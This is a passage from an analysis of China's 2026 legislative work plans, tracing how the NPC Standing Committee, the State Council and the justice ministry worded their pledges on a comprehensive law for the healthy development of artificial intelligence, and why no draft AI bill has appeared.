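Reuters led its coverage of the speech with the planned law on cross-border corruption, while Global Times included the AI pledge among the new points in the report and asked Xu Anbiao of the Standing Committee about it. He answered with the remark about balancing regulation and safeguarding. "Safeguarding" usually refers to the support and legal certainty that an industry gets from the state, so Xu was describing a law that would both regulate the industry and support it. Almost anyone in the Chinese debate could agree with that, including people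 who want licensing and people who want no general statute. Xu did not mention a draft or a date.

### The Standing Committee's plan

Both annual plans came out on 11 May. Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026), an English summary of the two, covers welfare, finance and corruption but does not mention AI.

A spokesperson for the legislature had previewed the committee's plan on 24 April. In Changhao Wei's translation, the preview lists, by subject, the bills for continued and initial review, and refers to the rest only as "a number of backup projects". In the preview, the spokesperson promised more research on financial legislation beyond the four finance bills already scheduled, but made no such promise for AI.

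The Standing Committee's plan has the same gap in its opening pages. They group the year's bills under themes such as the market economy, welfare and the environment, and AI is in none of them. It is also not among the 15 bills for continued review or the 19 for initial review. It comes at the very end of the backup projects. After 22 bills with titles, the last sentence of the list turns to "legislative projects" in four areas:

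- the fiscal and tax system
- support for agriculture
- online violence, meaning mass abuse and harassment on the internet
- the healthy development of AI (人工智能健康发展)

The schedule then repeats the 2024 instruction to press ahead with research and drafting. So for the second year in a row, the committee's schedule called for drafting, while its chairman had promised the deputies only research. The sentence still doesn't specify a drafter, title or deadline.

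The topics listed alongside AI in that sentence have changed since 2024, and online violence has replaced the more general heading of cyber governance. AI has appeared under the same description for three years running. This does not necessarily mean that work has stalled, since a ministry could have been drafting throughout. But the committee has not replaced "legislative projects" with the name of a law in any of the three reports.

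The plan's catch-all clause for unlisted bills that Party decisions require offers a second route for an AI bill. One of the clause's purposes is to "develop new quality productive forces" (发展新质生产力), a phrase that also appears in the approved work report. The corresponding clause in the five-year plan had named AI explicitly. The newer wording would easily cover an AI bill, but the clause still does not require anyone to draft one.

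### The cabinet asks for comprehensive legislation

The State Council went further than it had in 2025. In its preface, it promises to improve the governance of AI and to "accelerate comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence" (translated by Sun, 2026, in the AI regulation newsletter *Ctrl+AI+Reg*). In the equivalent sentence a year earlier, it referred only to advancing "legislative work".

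"Comprehensive" (综合性) legislation should at least cover AI as a field, so another single article like the one in the 2025 Cybersecurity Law amendment would not qualify. I think most readers of Chinese plans would take the phrase to mean a single statute, though it does not strictly require one. A State Council regulation or a package of several laws could also be comprehensive.

The lists of bills after the preface, however, which China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) translates in full, do not include an AI law. The cabinet intends to submit 14 bills to the Standing Committee, each with a named drafter, and is preparing another 28.

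Two of the 28 bills make the omission of an AI law look more deliberate than it did in 2025. The law on pharmacists, which was also dropped from the 2025 list, is back. The cabinet's plan also now includes a bill on aerospace, one of the sectors that Zhao had grouped with AI in 2025. The State Council was therefore willing to list bills that were not close to ready, but it still left out an AI law.

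A bill can also be missing from the cabinet's list because the cabinet has finished with it. China IP Law Update noted that the trademark law was missing, then added a correction after Changhao Wei pointed out that it was in the Standing Committee's plan. The committee had begun debating that bill in December 2025. The same explanation does not work for AI, because the committee had no AI bill pending.

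The preface then calls for faster work on legislation for elements that AI systems have in common, and for rules on the main settings in which people use AI. Sun's translation and China IP Law Update both list the common elements as data, computing power, algorithms, intellectual property, network security and supply chain security. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) has "data property rights" in place of intellectual property.

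The translation matters because the two terms cover different issues. Rules on intellectual property could settle whether developers may train models on copyrighted books and pictures, which Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law left open. Rules on data property rights would deal with who may hold, use and sell datasets, many of which contain no copyrighted work. Which of the two the cabinet meant depends on the plan's Chinese wording.

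The division between common elements and particular uses resembles the one that Wang Hongyu of the Standing Committee's legal staff drew in July 2024. The cabinet's plan allows for a short framework statute on the common elements, supplemented by more detailed regulations. It also allows for the detailed rules to come first and the statute to come much later or not at all.

Some of the detailed rules may already be on the way. The plan schedules 24 regulations for 2026, among them:

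- a revision of the rules on internet information services, which the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the police ministry are drafting together
- new rules on the security of industrial and supply chains
- a revision of the rules that protect the layout designs of computer chips

Changes to the copyright law's implementing rules and a regulation on graded network security protection are in a lower tier, with no drafters listed. The lists do not connect any of these to AI, and most of them would make sense even if AI did not exist. Sun notes that the cabinet had given no further details of its AI legislation and identifies the chip and internet rules as the related items. No regulation in either tier has computing power or algorithms in its title.

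Sun also reports that the Party's Central Committee approved the plan. The Party leadership has thus now endorsed comprehensive legislation as an aim, which weakens the explanation that an AI law was delayed because the Party had not asked for one. But the approval may be weak evidence, since the leadership also approves the cabinet's plan in other years, and no bill reached the legislature after an AI law's title appeared in the 2023 and 2024 plans. A general endorsement in a preface is also much weaker than the support for the finance law, which a Party plenum demanded by name.

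### The justice ministry's wording in May

Wu Zeng, a vice-minister of justice, described the cabinet's programme at a press conference on 27 May. According to the state broadcaster CCTV, Wu said the government would 加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法, or speed up the study and advancement of comprehensive legislation for AI's healthy development. Wu's ministry compiles the plan, so this wording is a useful guide to what the preface meant.

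Zhao had used the same word, 研究 (study or research), in March. Wu paired it with 推进 (advance), which promised somewhat more than study. The list used this pairing only for AI and the low-altitude economy, and the other items got plainer verbs. The government would "formulate" (制定) regulations on the unified national market, water supply, medicines, housing safety and road transport, and "revise" (修改) the customs law.

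In the same remarks, Wu praised "small-incision" (小切口) and "small, quick and nimble" lawmaking as ways to respond fast. The examples were narrow measures, such as an amendment to the food safety law and rules on supplying foreign cruise ships in port. A comprehensive AI law would be the opposite. The ministry may well want quick rules now and a general law when it is ready, but the kind of lawmaking it was proudest of makes a general law less urgent.

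Huang Wei, a deputy director of the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, outlined the legislature's schedule for the year at the same event, according to GMT8 Press' *The 2026 legislative work plan* (2026). CCTV's account of Wu's remarks includes no date for a draft AI law, no plan for public comment and no lead ministry.

### After May

China had not enacted an AI law by the beginning of December 2026. The official statements date from March to May, so they cannot show whether a ministry has since completed a draft or whether the State Council has since sent one to the Standing Committee.

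The two plans suggest that an AI bill submitted this year would be a surprise. In August the committee passed two bills that were not on its main schedule, on national defence mobilisation and on lawyers. Both were among the 14 that the cabinet had planned to submit, and their drafting bodies were named, so a reader of both plans would have expected them. An AI bill is neither among the 14 nor named among the committee's backup projects, so it would have to be submitted under the clause on Party decisions or the open-ended sentence at the end of the backup list.

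More news may come from the committee's late December session. By then, the NPC's special committees should also have answered the bills that deputies proposed in March. Deputies proposed 226, the fewest in at least two decades, which Changhao Wei attributes mainly to stricter checks before submission. The committees' answers are often more informative than the plans. For example, the science ministry's framework draft became public through the answers for 2024.
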